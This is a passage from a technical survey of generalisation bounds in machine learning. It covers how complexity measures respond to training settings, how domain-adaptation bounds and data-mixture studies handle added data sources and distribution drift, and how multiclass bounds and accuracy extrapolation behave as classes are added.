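The PAC-Bayes "origin" measure is less sensitive to training settings. Its formula is

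√( ( ‖w‖² / 4σ² + ln(m/δ) + 10 ) / m )

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and σ is the largest random disturbance of the weights that keeps the average training error at or below 10%. Zhang and Louis calculated it for ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The test errors differed clearly, falling fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10, but the three curves for the measure were nearly identical. This was true with both Adam and SGD. The measure falls as the training set grows, so it would pass a test of direction, but it can't predict how much a given amount of extra data will help on a particular task.

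The flat complexity term of the 2022 compression bound causes a similar problem. Dividing it by m gives a penalty that shrinks at the same rate for MNIST and CIFAR-10, as with the VC bound. The training error of the compressed, quantised network rises with m until it is close to that network's test error, probably because a network confined to a few thousand dimensions can fit a small sample better than a large one. By then, this training error makes up most of the bound, so Zhang and Louis doubt that the bound explains how the original network generalises.

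The marginal-likelihood bound put MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order, reproduced the different slopes of their learning curves, and rose smoothly with label corruption. The datasets aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and Louis had to reduce each one to two classes to calculate the bound.

They also shuffled the pixels of MNIST images, using 10,000 images for training. A fully connected network treats an image as a list of numbers, so applying the same shuffle to every image makes no real difference to it. Its error stayed at about 3% and the marginal-likelihood bound stayed at 14.2%. Shuffling each image differently destroys the useful information, and this raised the error to about 50%, the rate for random guessing between two classes, and the bound to 53.2%. ResNet-50 relies on neighbouring pixels, so even the shared shuffle raised its error from about 2% to 5%,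 and the bound rose from 10.1% to 17.0%.

The path norm did not track the error in this test. For ResNet-50 trained with SGD and stopped at its best accuracy, it was 2,973 when the error was 2.5% and 67 when random shuffling raised the error to 46%.

### Scoring instability

To compare more measures, Zhang and Louis gave each one an instability score. They took all pairs of trained networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, and calculated the absolute difference between the natural logarithms of the measure's values for each pair. The score is the median of these differences. A score of 0.69 (ln 2) means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks that are about equally accurate.

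The experiments used three architectures, trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The table gives the median over the six combinations of architecture and dataset.

| Measure | Instability score | Typical factor between equally accurate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes, origin version | 0.084 | 1.09 |
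| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, origin version | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10^28 |

The last figure is enormous because it comes from multiplying across many layers. For a much shallower network on CIFAR-10, the factor was about 38. A second version of the score subtracts the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. This version stayed high for the unstable measures, so the training settings caused most of the variation rather than chance.

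A low score doesn't make a measure good. The parameter count gets a perfect score because it doesn't depend on training, yet it correlated negatively with the gap in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient.

### Larger weights with the same predictions

Networks with equal test errors may still make different predictions, which could justify a measure that differs between them. Zhang and Louis rule out this justification in a special case. Many modern networks rescale their internal signals to a standard size after each layer. If a network does this throughout, multiplying all its weights by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged.

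If the weights become ten times larger, the gradient of the loss becomes ten times smaller, so the learning rate must be 100 times larger to move the weights by the same proportion. Building on 2019 work by Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora, Zhang and Louis prove that an ordinary training run has an equivalent run with an exponentially growing learning rate and a weight decay adjusted to match. The two networks make identical predictions at every step, but at step t the second network's weights are α^−t times the first's, for a suitable α below 1. If this ratio grows by 0.05% per step, it reaches about 150 after 10,000 steps.

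They tried this with a fully connected network on MNIST. As they increased the growth rate, the test error stayed near 10%, while the PAC-Bayes measures and path norms rose by many orders of magnitude. Dividing the path norm by the margin doesn't help, because the outputs, and therefore the margins, don't change. Dziugaite and colleagues had made a similar point about linear classifiers, for which some bounds depend on the length of the weight vector although the predictions depend only on its direction.

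The bounds remain valid, but a change in such a measure need not reflect any change in what the network has learned.

### Objections and replies

Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a measure to report a three-part audit: how the measure responds to a different optimiser or learning rate, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty or follows label noise, and whether it keeps drifting after the network has fitted the training set.

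Some researchers think a measure should be sensitive to the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which classifier training finds. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the predictions change in a way that matters. They object only to measures that change greatly while the test error and predictions stay essentially the same. The rescaling result supports this objection better than the path-norm curves do, because only the rescaling guarantees identical predictions.

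Another objection is that normalised measures already correct for the size of the weights. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested several such measures and still found reversals. But their scores give the objection some support, because the magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure typically varied by only 9% between equally accurate networks.

Critics can also question using the marginal-likelihood bound as a standard. The infinite-width theory behind it leaves out the optimiser and how real networks learn features from data, so the bound may be stable because it omits things that matter. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and call the bound a calibration tool, "not an oracle". Where the infinite-width theory fits poorly, they recommend repeating the audit to see whether another measure follows the error better.

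### Only fixed benchmarks

In all these comparisons, the test images came from the same benchmark as the training images. When Dziugaite and colleagues varied the training-set size, they drew the smaller sets at random from the larger ones, so a bigger set was a larger sample of the same data. Replacing MNIST with CIFAR-10 changes the distribution, but it also replaces the whole training set and test set. A newer comparison, *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), tests measures of sharpness and complexity in pairs, but each of its main settings fixes the dataset and varies only the training choices. Some of its tests pool networks from several settings without combining their training data. None of these studies added a second source of images or an eleventh class to an existing training set, so even a measure that passed every test might not track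 the gap after such a change.

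## When more data means a different distribution

When a team uses up its first source of data and turns to another, the data distribution D changes with the training-set size m, so each point on the learning curve corresponds to a different distribution.

### One distribution for each training-set size

Suppose a training set contains m_1 examples from source D_1, m_2 from D_2, and so on up to D_k, with m examples in total. Its distribution is the mixture

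D_m = (m_1/m) · D_1 + (m_2/m) · D_2 + … + (m_k/m) · D_k

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes how the mix of training data changes when a team uses all the data from one source before adding the next. If the team has 10,000 records from one hospital and adds 30,000 from another, the first hospital's share of the training data falls from 100% to 25%.

A data set with a fixed number of examples from each source isn't strictly an i.i.d. sample from D_m, because the number from each source would vary at random in an i.i.d. sample. The simplest bounds still hold, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples but not identically distributed ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) use this fact in *A theory of learning from different domains* to prove that the usual exponential bound holds for pooled data if every example has equal weight. The finite-class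 bound therefore still limits the gap between the training loss and L_mix(h), the expected loss on D_m.

But the team may care only about one target distribution, such as the patients of its own hospital. The gap that matters is then

L_target(h) − L_S(h) = [L_target(h) − L_mix(h)] + [L_mix(h) − L_S(h)]

Ordinary bounds limit only L_mix(h) − L_S(h). They don't limit L_target(h) − L_mix(h), which is the effect of distribution shift, and more data can increase this effect.

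The choice of test set determines which gap an experiment measures. Held-back examples from the pooled data estimate L_mix, while a fixed test set from the target estimates L_target. If a team redraws its test set from the pooled data whenever it adds a source, the measured gap could shrink while the model gets worse for the team's own patients.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David and colleagues limit the effect of distribution shift for classifiers with two classes. Their theorem relates a source distribution to a target, and D_m can serve as the source. Every model h in H satisfies

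L_target(h) ≤ L_mix(h) + ½d + λ

The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on inputs from D_m and how often they disagree on inputs from the target. The term λ is the lowest sum of error on D_m and error on the target that any single model in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two models disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on D_m, and on D_m they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most L_mix(h) + ½d + λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the target and on D_m.

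An ordinary bound and labelled training data give a limit on L_mix(h), and the divergence can be estimated using only unlabelled inputs from both distributions. Estimating λ usually requires labelled target data, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a model from another source.

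Yet λ alone can make the bound vacuous. Suppose two hospitals have identical patient populations but use opposite codes for "died" and "survived". The divergence is zero, but a model that is perfect on one hospital's records is wrong on every record from the other. Every model's error rates on the two hospitals add up to 1, so λ, the smallest such sum, is 1, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

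The divergence is also hard to measure. Researchers usually train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. If its error rate is e on equal numbers from each, the estimate of ½d is 1 − 2e, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it is always right. But this is a lower limit on ½d, and a guarantee needs an upper limit, which Ben-David and colleagues call computationally intractable to find for linear classifiers. The theorem also adds an allowance for seeing only a sample of the inputs. For the linear classifiers in their experiments, which have a VC dimension of 1,601, this allowance is about 9.7 with 5,000 unlabelled examples from each distribution, which alone makes the bound vacuous.

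### When an added source raises the bound

An example shows the trade-off between the sampling term and the divergence. A team starts with 10,000 examples from a source whose ½d from the target is 0.05, with a sampling term of 0.2. It then adds 90,000 examples. The sampling term falls as 1/√m. We assume that divergences mix linearly and that the training loss and λ stay the same.

| Training set | Sampling term | Divergence | Sum |
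|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| Plus 90,000 from the same source | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.11 |
| Plus 90,000 at divergence 0.15 | 0.063 | 0.140 | 0.20 |
| Plus 90,000 at divergence 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.275 | 0.34 |

The last three training sets are the same size, so a formula that contains only m and a fixed H gives them the same value. With the most distant source, the sum peaks at 0.34 at 62,500 training examples and then falls slowly towards 0.3, so adding more of that source never brings it back to 0.25. The linear assumption matters little here, because the definition of ½d puts the pooled value between 0.265 and 0.275 in any case.

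The norm-based bounds on MNIST rose even though only the amount of data had changed. Here the bound rises because the training data have moved away from the target, though the model's error on the target may still fall.

Shen and colleagues prove a more general condition under which the divergence rises. Their lemma covers f-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under any of these, a mixture is at most as far from the target as the weighted average of its sources. Let c be the difference between that average and the mixture's actual divergence, δ(D_m). If the newest source D_k supplied m_k of the m examples, adding it cannot have reduced the divergence when

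δ(D_k) ≥ δ(D_m) + c · m/m_k

With linear mixing, c is zero, and the condition holds in the example because 0.3 exceeds 0.275. The value of c is large when the sources have biases that offset each other. If one website has only indoor photographs and another only outdoor ones, the pooled data can be closer than either source to a target that contains both kinds. Adding a source can therefore lower the divergence, even if that source alone is far from the target.

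A team can also give target examples more weight than source examples. Ben-David and colleagues calculate the weights that minimise their bound, and find that the best weight for source data is zero once there are enough target examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the threshold is the VC dimension divided by A², where A is the total divergence, including λ. With a VC dimension of 1,601 and A at 0.715, it is about 3,130 target examples. At that point the sampling error from target data alone is about as small as A, the bias that source data would add, so even unlimited source data cannot improve the bound.

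They compared the test error of classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative with an approximate version of the bound, which left out λ, a term they judged negligible for this task. Clothing reviews were the target, and reviews of other products were the sources. As the weight on clothing reviews changed, the bound and the test error had similarly shaped curves, and the weight that minimised the bound also gave a low error. But the bound's values were too large to be useful, since the divergence alone was well above ½ for books and DVDs.

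### Adding hospitals

Shen and colleagues tested how training on data from several hospitals affects real models. They chose the 12 hospitals with the most usable records in eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays in the United States. They took 1,500 training cases and 400 test cases from each hospital, and trained over 28,000 models to predict which patients would die. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor.

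For logistic regression, adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. At hospital 73, a model trained on data from hospital 199 beat one trained on local data by 0.06. This may be because hospital 73's own data included few deaths to learn from, only about 28 in 1,500 cases at its mortality rate of 1.9%.

To choose which hospitals to add, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, much as Ben-David and colleagues had done with reviews. The more easily the classifier told them apart, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other. The correlation was −0.30, so how easily the records could be told apart accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not correlate significantly with performance.

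At hospital 199, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.842 with local data alone. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. (Both results are labelled "worst three" in the paper's text, but the higher figure belongs to the closest hospitals.) Both additions contained the same number of cases, so the amount of data cannot explain the 0.029 difference. Adding a sample of the same size from all the remaining hospitals left the AUC at 0.842.

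These differences are small for test sets of 400 patients, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died, although averaging over 25 data splits makes them steadier. One exception was an LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences, whose predictions at hospital 443 improved slightly even with data from the three furthest hospitals. Shen and colleagues relate this to the common belief that deep networks benefit more from extra data. The study shows that more data can hurt, but it didn't calculate a generalisation bound for any of the models, so we can't tell whether a domain-adaptation bound would have predicted where.

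### When a different source helps

The domain-adaptation bound increases with any divergence from the target. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, prove that a difference between sources can help. They study linear regression with a target source and an auxiliary source that share the same true coefficients. The variance of the inputs in the k-th direction is k^−α₁ in the target data and k^−α₂ in the auxiliary data. If α₁ is larger than α₂, the auxiliary inputs vary relatively more in directions that barely appear in the target data, so the model learns the coefficients for those directions sooner.

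Wu and colleagues study the best rate that any method can guarantee for the target error beyond unavoidable noise, given m_1 target examples and m_1^γ auxiliary examples. Mixing the two sources gives a faster rate than either alone only if α₁ − α₂ is greater than 1 and γ lies between a critical value and 1. Below the critical value, the auxiliary data help only with coefficients that can already be estimated well from the target data. When γ is at least 1, the auxiliary data alone achieve the same rate as the mixture.

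In one of their simulations, α₁ is 3.2, α₂ is 1.2 and the critical value is about 0.55. With γ = 0.8, a team with 10,000 target examples would have about 1,600 auxiliary ones. Their formulas predict that 16 times as much target data, with the auxiliary data growing according to γ, cuts the excess error about 12-fold, compared with 8.5-fold for the target data alone and 9.2-fold for the auxiliary data alone. A bound that simply adds a penalty for divergence cannot show this improvement.

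Wu and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model with 81.5 million parameters. The target data was text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the auxiliary data came from the six other parts of SlimPajama, a public collection of training text. The target data grew from about 4 million tokens to as many as 21 million. With γ = 1.25, the loss on StackExchange fell faster for the mixture than for either source alone. With γ = 0.75 or 1.75, the rate did not noticeably improve.

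This agrees with the theory only broadly, because the successful value of γ lies outside the range the theorem gives for regression. The data also grew only about fivefold, a short range for estimating a rate. But the experiment varied the mixture as real growth does. With γ = 1.25, the auxiliary share rose from 50% to 60% as the data grew, so every point on the learning curve had its own D_m.

Developers of larger models usually fit a formula to the results of small training runs. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts the loss on a chosen target from the mixture weights, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The formula worked for language models, image models and models that combine the two, and mixture weights chosen with small models also worked well for much larger ones. The formula assumes unlimited fresh data from every source.

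*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) drops that assumption. When target text is scarce, developers repeat it, and each repetition helps less than the one before. If they mix in general text, the model can benefit from far more repetition than if it trained on the target text alone. The best mixture depends on the amount of target text and the computing budget. Repetition also complicates m, because a bound can count only new examples as new evidence. Unlike a generalisation bound, the paper's scaling laws include the mixture weights as a variable, but they offer no guarantee outside the conditions in which researchers fitted them.

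### Rebuilding a test set by the same rules

Even a careful attempt to collect more of the same data can change the distribution. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They followed the original procedures, taking images from the same sources and giving labellers the same kind of instructions. Existing models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points on the ImageNet one. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

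The drop in accuracy on the new test sets is too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error for 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If the drop came from researchers' years of tuning models to the old test sets, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to a difference in distribution, although they could not rule out that tuning had lowered every model's new score by a similar amount.

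They also showed how easily the distribution can change. For each candidate image, they recorded the selection frequency, which is the share of paid workers who picked the image as an example of its class. They then made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the average selection frequency was 0.73, close to that of the original images. It was 3.2 points lower at 0.85 and 2.1 points higher at 0.93.

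Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the new images matched the originals less closely than it seemed. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is noisy, so some images reached the required frequency by luck and were harder to recognise than the originals. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

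Their correction explains much of the shift, but the rebuilt test set still had a different distribution from the original, because of a detail its builders had tried to control. In a theorem, D is fixed, but for ImageNet it depends on the search terms, the date, the workers and the rule for accepting an image, and nobody can write it down exactly.

A bound that is correct for one distribution may therefore fail on another. One older CIFAR-10 network in the study had an error of 11.5% on the original test set and 22.5% on the new one. An upper bound of 16.6%, the figure from the 2022 compression bound, could be correct for such a network on the original distribution yet well below its error on the new images.

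### Drift, and learners that change their own data

Data from a single source can also change over time, sometimes because of the model itself, as when operators reroute traffic in response to a congestion forecast. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) covers both changes caused by the model and changes with other causes in one theorem.

At each step, the learner uses its current model and records the loss on data from the current distribution. The distribution then moves, partly because of outside events and partly because of the learner's actions. The theorem compares the average recorded loss over T steps with the average loss that each model would have one step later, under the next distribution. On average, the difference is at most of order

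1/√T + C_T/T

Here C_T is a budget for the total distance the distribution moves, apart from a small correction for the learner's actions. Zaichyk measures this in Fisher–Rao distance, which for a bell curve of fixed width is the number of standard deviations its mean shifts.

For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem's constants give roughly 1.25/√T + 0.5 · C_T/T. If the mean moves by 0.02 standard deviations at every step, C_T grows in proportion to T and the drift term stays at 0.01. The sampling term falls to 0.01 after about 15,700 steps, making the total 0.02. More data can then reduce that total by at most half. If the drift stops, C_T stays fixed and the drift term shrinks as 1/T.

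Zaichyk also proves that no better rate can hold for every process of this kind, and that the recorded losses may not reveal the drift. The proof uses many small moves away from a starting distribution and back. Doubling the number of moves while halving their size leaves the total effect on the loss unchanged, but halves the statistical evidence that any move occurred. A team may therefore need to monitor more than the model's losses.

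The theorem requires distributions that change smoothly with a set of parameters, and it covers only the next step, so it doesn't bound the loss of a model that a team trains once on old data and uses for years. Many other bounds for changing data measure drift by the largest change in expected loss across all models in H, which brings back the worst case that made uniform convergence loose. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) avoids this by separating drift from learning error.

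General bounds have so far been of little use to teams deciding whether to retrain a model. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) assume that the data at each time step come from a different distribution. They derive a limit on how many times retraining can be worthwhile. This limit depends on how much one more round of data can change a model's performance, and they find general bounds on that change too loose to help. Their method instead forecasts the accuracy of current and future models from the performance of earlier models, of which there are usually no more than 10 to 20. On seven datasets, it made better retraining decisions than existing methods.

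## Adding classes to a classification task

Adding classes, unlike adding hospitals or websites to a training set, increases the number of possible answers from k_1 to k_2, so the task changes along with the data. This happens even when the team has training examples of every new class, and classes with no examples are harder still.

### What changes at once

Suppose a team has 1,000 photographs of each of 10 animals and then adds 90 more animals. Ninety of the 100 classes never occurred under the old data distribution D. The network needs 90 more outputs, so the set of models H changes too. If the team collects 1,000 photographs of each new animal, the training-set size m grows tenfold to 100,000. If it can collect only 10,000 photographs in total, each class has 100. The task also becomes harder for the old animals, because a photograph of a horse now has 99 possible wrong answers instead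 of nine, and one of the new animals may look similar to a horse, as a donkey does.

Adding classes also raises the error rate that a bound must fall below to be useful. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time with 10 equally common classes and 99% with 100. An upper bound of 95% on the error rate is therefore vacuous with 10 classes but not with 100.

### How multiclass bounds depend on the number of classes

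Most bounds for multiclass problems contain the number of classes, k. In *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017) review older bounds that grow with the square of k, in proportion to k, or with its square root, and prove new bounds that grow only logarithmically. The table shows how each kind would change if k rose from 10 to 1,000 and everything else in the numerator stayed the same. In the last column, the number of examples per class is constant.

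| Growth with k | Same amount of data | 100 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 10,000 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| Linear | 100 times larger | 10 times larger |
| Square root | 10 times larger | unchanged |
| Logarithmic | 3 times larger | 3.3 times smaller |

Many of the older proofs are loose because they treat the classes separately. A classifier scores each class and picks the highest. The proofs replace the complexity of the highest score with the sum of the complexities of the k separate scores, as if each class could use the whole limit on the size of the weights. With two classes and one weight each, the limit w_1² + w_2² ≤ 1 becomes the weaker requirement that neither weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, which allows a weight vector of length √2. With k classes, the length can reach √k. Lei and colleagues keep the joint limit throughout the proof. Their logarithmic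 bounds cover two standard linear methods, multinomial logistic regression and a common type of support vector machine.

The logarithmic growth assumes that the limit on the weight vectors' combined length stays fixed as k rises. If each new class needs a weight vector as long as the old ones, the combined length grows as √k, and for a fixed m the bound grows at least as fast. Growing norms raised the MNIST bounds in a similar way.

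Even a bound that tracks the error well with two classes can get worse as the number of classes grows. *RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) adds unlabelled examples to the training set, gives them random labels, and measures how well the trained model fits those labels. If the model fits the real labels but not the random ones, its true error must be low. For deep networks, the proof needs an extra assumption. In tests on images and text, the bound stayed close to the test error.

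In the version of the bound for k classes, the main term is k times the amount by which accuracy on the random labels exceeds chance. If that accuracy is one percentage point above chance, the term adds 2 points to the error bound with two classes and 100 points with 100 classes. The allowance for sampling also grows roughly in proportion to k. Reducing it to 10 points, at 95% confidence, takes about 120,000 randomly labelled examples for 10 classes and 9.7 million for 100.

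### Why a bound on the gap doesn't predict accuracy

Suppose a team trains only the last layer of a network, which has 512 16-bit weights per class, on 10,000 images per class. The weights and images both grow in proportion to the number of classes, so the finite-hypothesis-class bound on the generalisation gap stays at about 0.53 as classes are added. Accuracy, however, would probably differ greatly between 10 classes and 1,000.

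A tighter bound would not solve this problem. If a classifier has 5% training error and 6% true error with 10 classes, and 40% and 41% with 1,000, the gap is one percentage point in both cases. The lost accuracy appears as higher training error, and a bound on the gap does not limit training error, as Ebtekar and colleagues stressed. Once a team has trained on all 1,000 classes, it can measure the training error and add the bound to get an upper limit on the true error. But a team that has only 10 classes cannot use this method to predict whether collecting 990 more is worthwhile.

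### Learnable problems without uniform convergence

A set of models is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, can get as close as desired to the accuracy of the best model in the set, whatever the data distribution. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) notes that learnability is equivalent to uniform convergence when the number of labels is bounded. This equivalence fails with unlimited labels: Natarajan found a learnable set without uniform convergence in 1988, and Daniely, Sabato and colleagues gave a simple example in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (2013).

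The construction can be described as a secret club in a large population. The correct label for a member is the complete membership list, and the correct label for anyone else is a star. H contains one model for every possible club, so a single labelled example of a member is enough to identify the correct model.

If every person in the training set has a star, the learner has seen no membership list, and a sensible one answers "star" for everyone. Its error reaches ε only if members make up at least ε of the distribution and none of them is among the m training examples, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. For an error below 1% with 95% confidence, 300 examples are enough, however many labels there are.

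Another learner might predict that everyone outside the sample belongs to the club, which also gives zero training error. But if the club is empty and the population is a million equally likely people, this learner misclassifies 99.97% of them after 300 examples. H contains this model, so a uniform convergence bound for H must be close to 1. If the population is infinite, no sample size is large enough for every distribution.

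This failure is milder than the one Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2019. For any given club, the sensible learner returns one of only two models, so uniform convergence holds for the models it produces. Daniely and colleagues conclude more generally that a good learner should consider only a few models for each possible truth.

*Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) goes further by allowing only clubs that contain exactly half the population. If the data come only from non-members, every label is a star. A learner that must return a model from H has to treat half the population as members, and with few examples it will be wrong about roughly half the non-members. A learner that can return a model outside H can answer "star" for everyone and make no errors on these data. Some problems are therefore learnable only by algorithms that can return a model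 outside H.

### How much data unlimited labels require

The VC dimension applies only to two classes, so theorists have proposed several replacements. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which models in H can match or differ from some reference labelling in every possible pattern. It determines how much data the worst learner with minimal training error needs. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which we can choose two different labels per input such that models in H produce every combination of the chosen labels. In the club example, the graph dimension is the size of the population and the Natarajan dimension is 1.

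With k classes, the graph dimension is at most 4.67 log₂ k times the Natarajan dimension, or about 47 times for 1,000 classes. For ordinary tasks, good and bad learners therefore differ by a limited factor. A good learner can succeed where a bad one fails only when k is unlimited.

Natarajan asked whether a finite Natarajan dimension is always enough for learning. In *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) proved that it is not, by constructing a set of classifiers with Natarajan dimension 1 that no algorithm can learn. They showed that the correct measure is the DS dimension, proposed earlier by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz. The DS dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which H contains a finite collection of labellings such that, for every labelling and every input, another labelling in the collection differs only on that input.

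One such collection for two inputs is ax, bx, by, cy, cz and az, where the first letter is the first input's label and the second letter is the second input's. If the first label is a, the second can be x or z. Every other label also leaves two possibilities, so a learner that sees one label of a randomly chosen pair guesses the other wrongly at least half the time. But the Natarajan dimension of this collection is only 1, because no choice of two labels for each input has all four combinations in the collection.

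Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, settled how much data is needed when some model in H makes no errors. A suitable algorithm reaches an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ 9.64 · (DS + ln(2/δ)) / ε

where DS is the DS dimension. No algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. With a DS dimension of 10, about 2,600 examples are enough for 5% error with 95% confidence, whether there are 10 labels or a billion. If the labels are noisy, both dimensions matter. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) shows that the Natarajan dimension then determines the amount of data needed for very small ε.

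New classes can increase the amount of data needed even though k doesn't appear in the formula. For linear classifiers, the Natarajan dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes, and the DS dimension is at least as large, so the data requirement grows too. The formula applies to a majority vote over specially constructed predictors, which are generally impractical to compute, and not to a network trained by gradient descent.

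### Classes as a random sample

None of these theorems predicts accuracy at a larger k. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016), in *How many faces can be recognized?*, explain that no useful limit can follow from the old classes alone, because the old classes may be easy to tell apart and the new ones almost identical, or the reverse. They therefore treat both the k_1 old classes and the larger set of k_2 classes as independent draws from one class distribution, just as an ordinary bound treats examples as independent draws from D.

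The second assumption is that the score for each class depends only on the input and on that class's own training examples. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, call a classifier that meets this assumption a marginal classifier. One example is a system that compares a photograph with the average of the training photographs for each class.

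For a given test input, let C be the probability that the right class outscores one randomly drawn wrong class. The classifier is correct if the right class outscores all k − 1 wrong ones. Their scores are independent draws, so the probability of this is C^(k−1). Averaging over test inputs gives

expected accuracy with k classes = average of C^(k−1)

The average depends on how C varies between inputs, so accuracy on pairs of classes is a poor guide to accuracy on many classes. The table compares two classifiers that are both about 99% accurate on pairs.

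| Classes | C = 0.99 for every input | C = 0.9999 for 90% of inputs and 0.9 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 89% |
| 1,000 | below 0.01% | 81% |

The first classifier makes occasional mistakes on every input, so with enough classes it is almost certain to get any given input wrong. The second concentrates its mistakes on a tenth of the inputs. It soon gets those wrong as classes are added, but remains reliable on the rest. The two would differ by only three points on a test with 10 classes.

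Among all classifiers with 99% accuracy on pairs, the first one has the lowest possible accuracy with 100 classes. The highest possible is 99%. With 1,000 classes, the first classifier does worse than random guessing. Zheng and colleagues prove that a classifier cannot do worse than random guessing if its scores come from the exact probability distribution of each class, because larger values of C are then always at least as likely as smaller ones. If such a classifier were 99% accurate on pairs, it would be at least 43% accurate with 100 classes.

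### Extrapolating from the first classes

For any number of classes up to k_1, a team can estimate the expected accuracy without retraining by counting how many wrong classes the right class outscores on each test input. Estimating it for more classes is harder because each input provides only k_1 − 1 comparisons. With k_1 = 10, the right class outscores all nine wrong classes 91% of the time for an input with C = 0.99, and almost always for one with C = 0.9999, so the data barely distinguish the two inputs. Zheng and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, no unbiased estimate exists for more than k_1 classes.

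The forecasts can nevertheless extend far beyond the number of classes tested. In 2008 Kendrick Kay and colleagues used brain scans to identify which of 1,750 photographs a person was looking at, with more than 75% accuracy. They estimated that the set would have to grow to about 3 billion photographs before accuracy fell below 10%. Their method, as later researchers adapted it, estimates C by smoothing the distribution of wrong scores. The 2017 method by Zheng and colleagues instead fits a curve for the distribution of C to the accuracies observed with fewer classes.

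*Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2020) combines the two kinds of information in a method called CleaneX. A small neural network receives the scores of the right class and the k_1 − 1 wrong classes for one input, and estimates C. Training adjusts the network until the average of C^(k−1) matches the observed accuracy for every k up to k_1. Raising the same estimates of C to the power k_2 − 1 and averaging the results gives the forecast.

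In the main simulations, each class was a point in a five-dimensional space, with 10 examples scattered around it. The simulations extrapolated from 100 or 500 classes to 2,000, with 50 repetitions of each of eight settings. CleaneX's typical error, measured over the whole curve from 2 to 2,000 classes, was below five percentage points in almost all settings. CleaneX beat the regression method in seven of the eight settings starting from 100 classes, and the two were about equal starting from 500. The smoothing method did worst throughout.

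The researchers then tested the methods on real data. The percentages show how much smaller or larger CleaneX's average error was than each alternative's.

| Data | Classes | Compared with regression | Compared with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 10 to 100 | 18% smaller | 7% smaller |
| Photographs of faces | 200 to 1,672 | 32% smaller | larger (smoothing was 38% better) |
| Brain scans | 200 to 1,000 | 22% smaller | 73% smaller |

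CleaneX was the most consistent method, but not always the best. Much of the remaining error came from the choice of the first k_1 classes, since an unusually easy or difficult set makes every method less accurate. The error measure averages over the whole curve, including the already observed part up to k_1, so it can understate the error at k_2.

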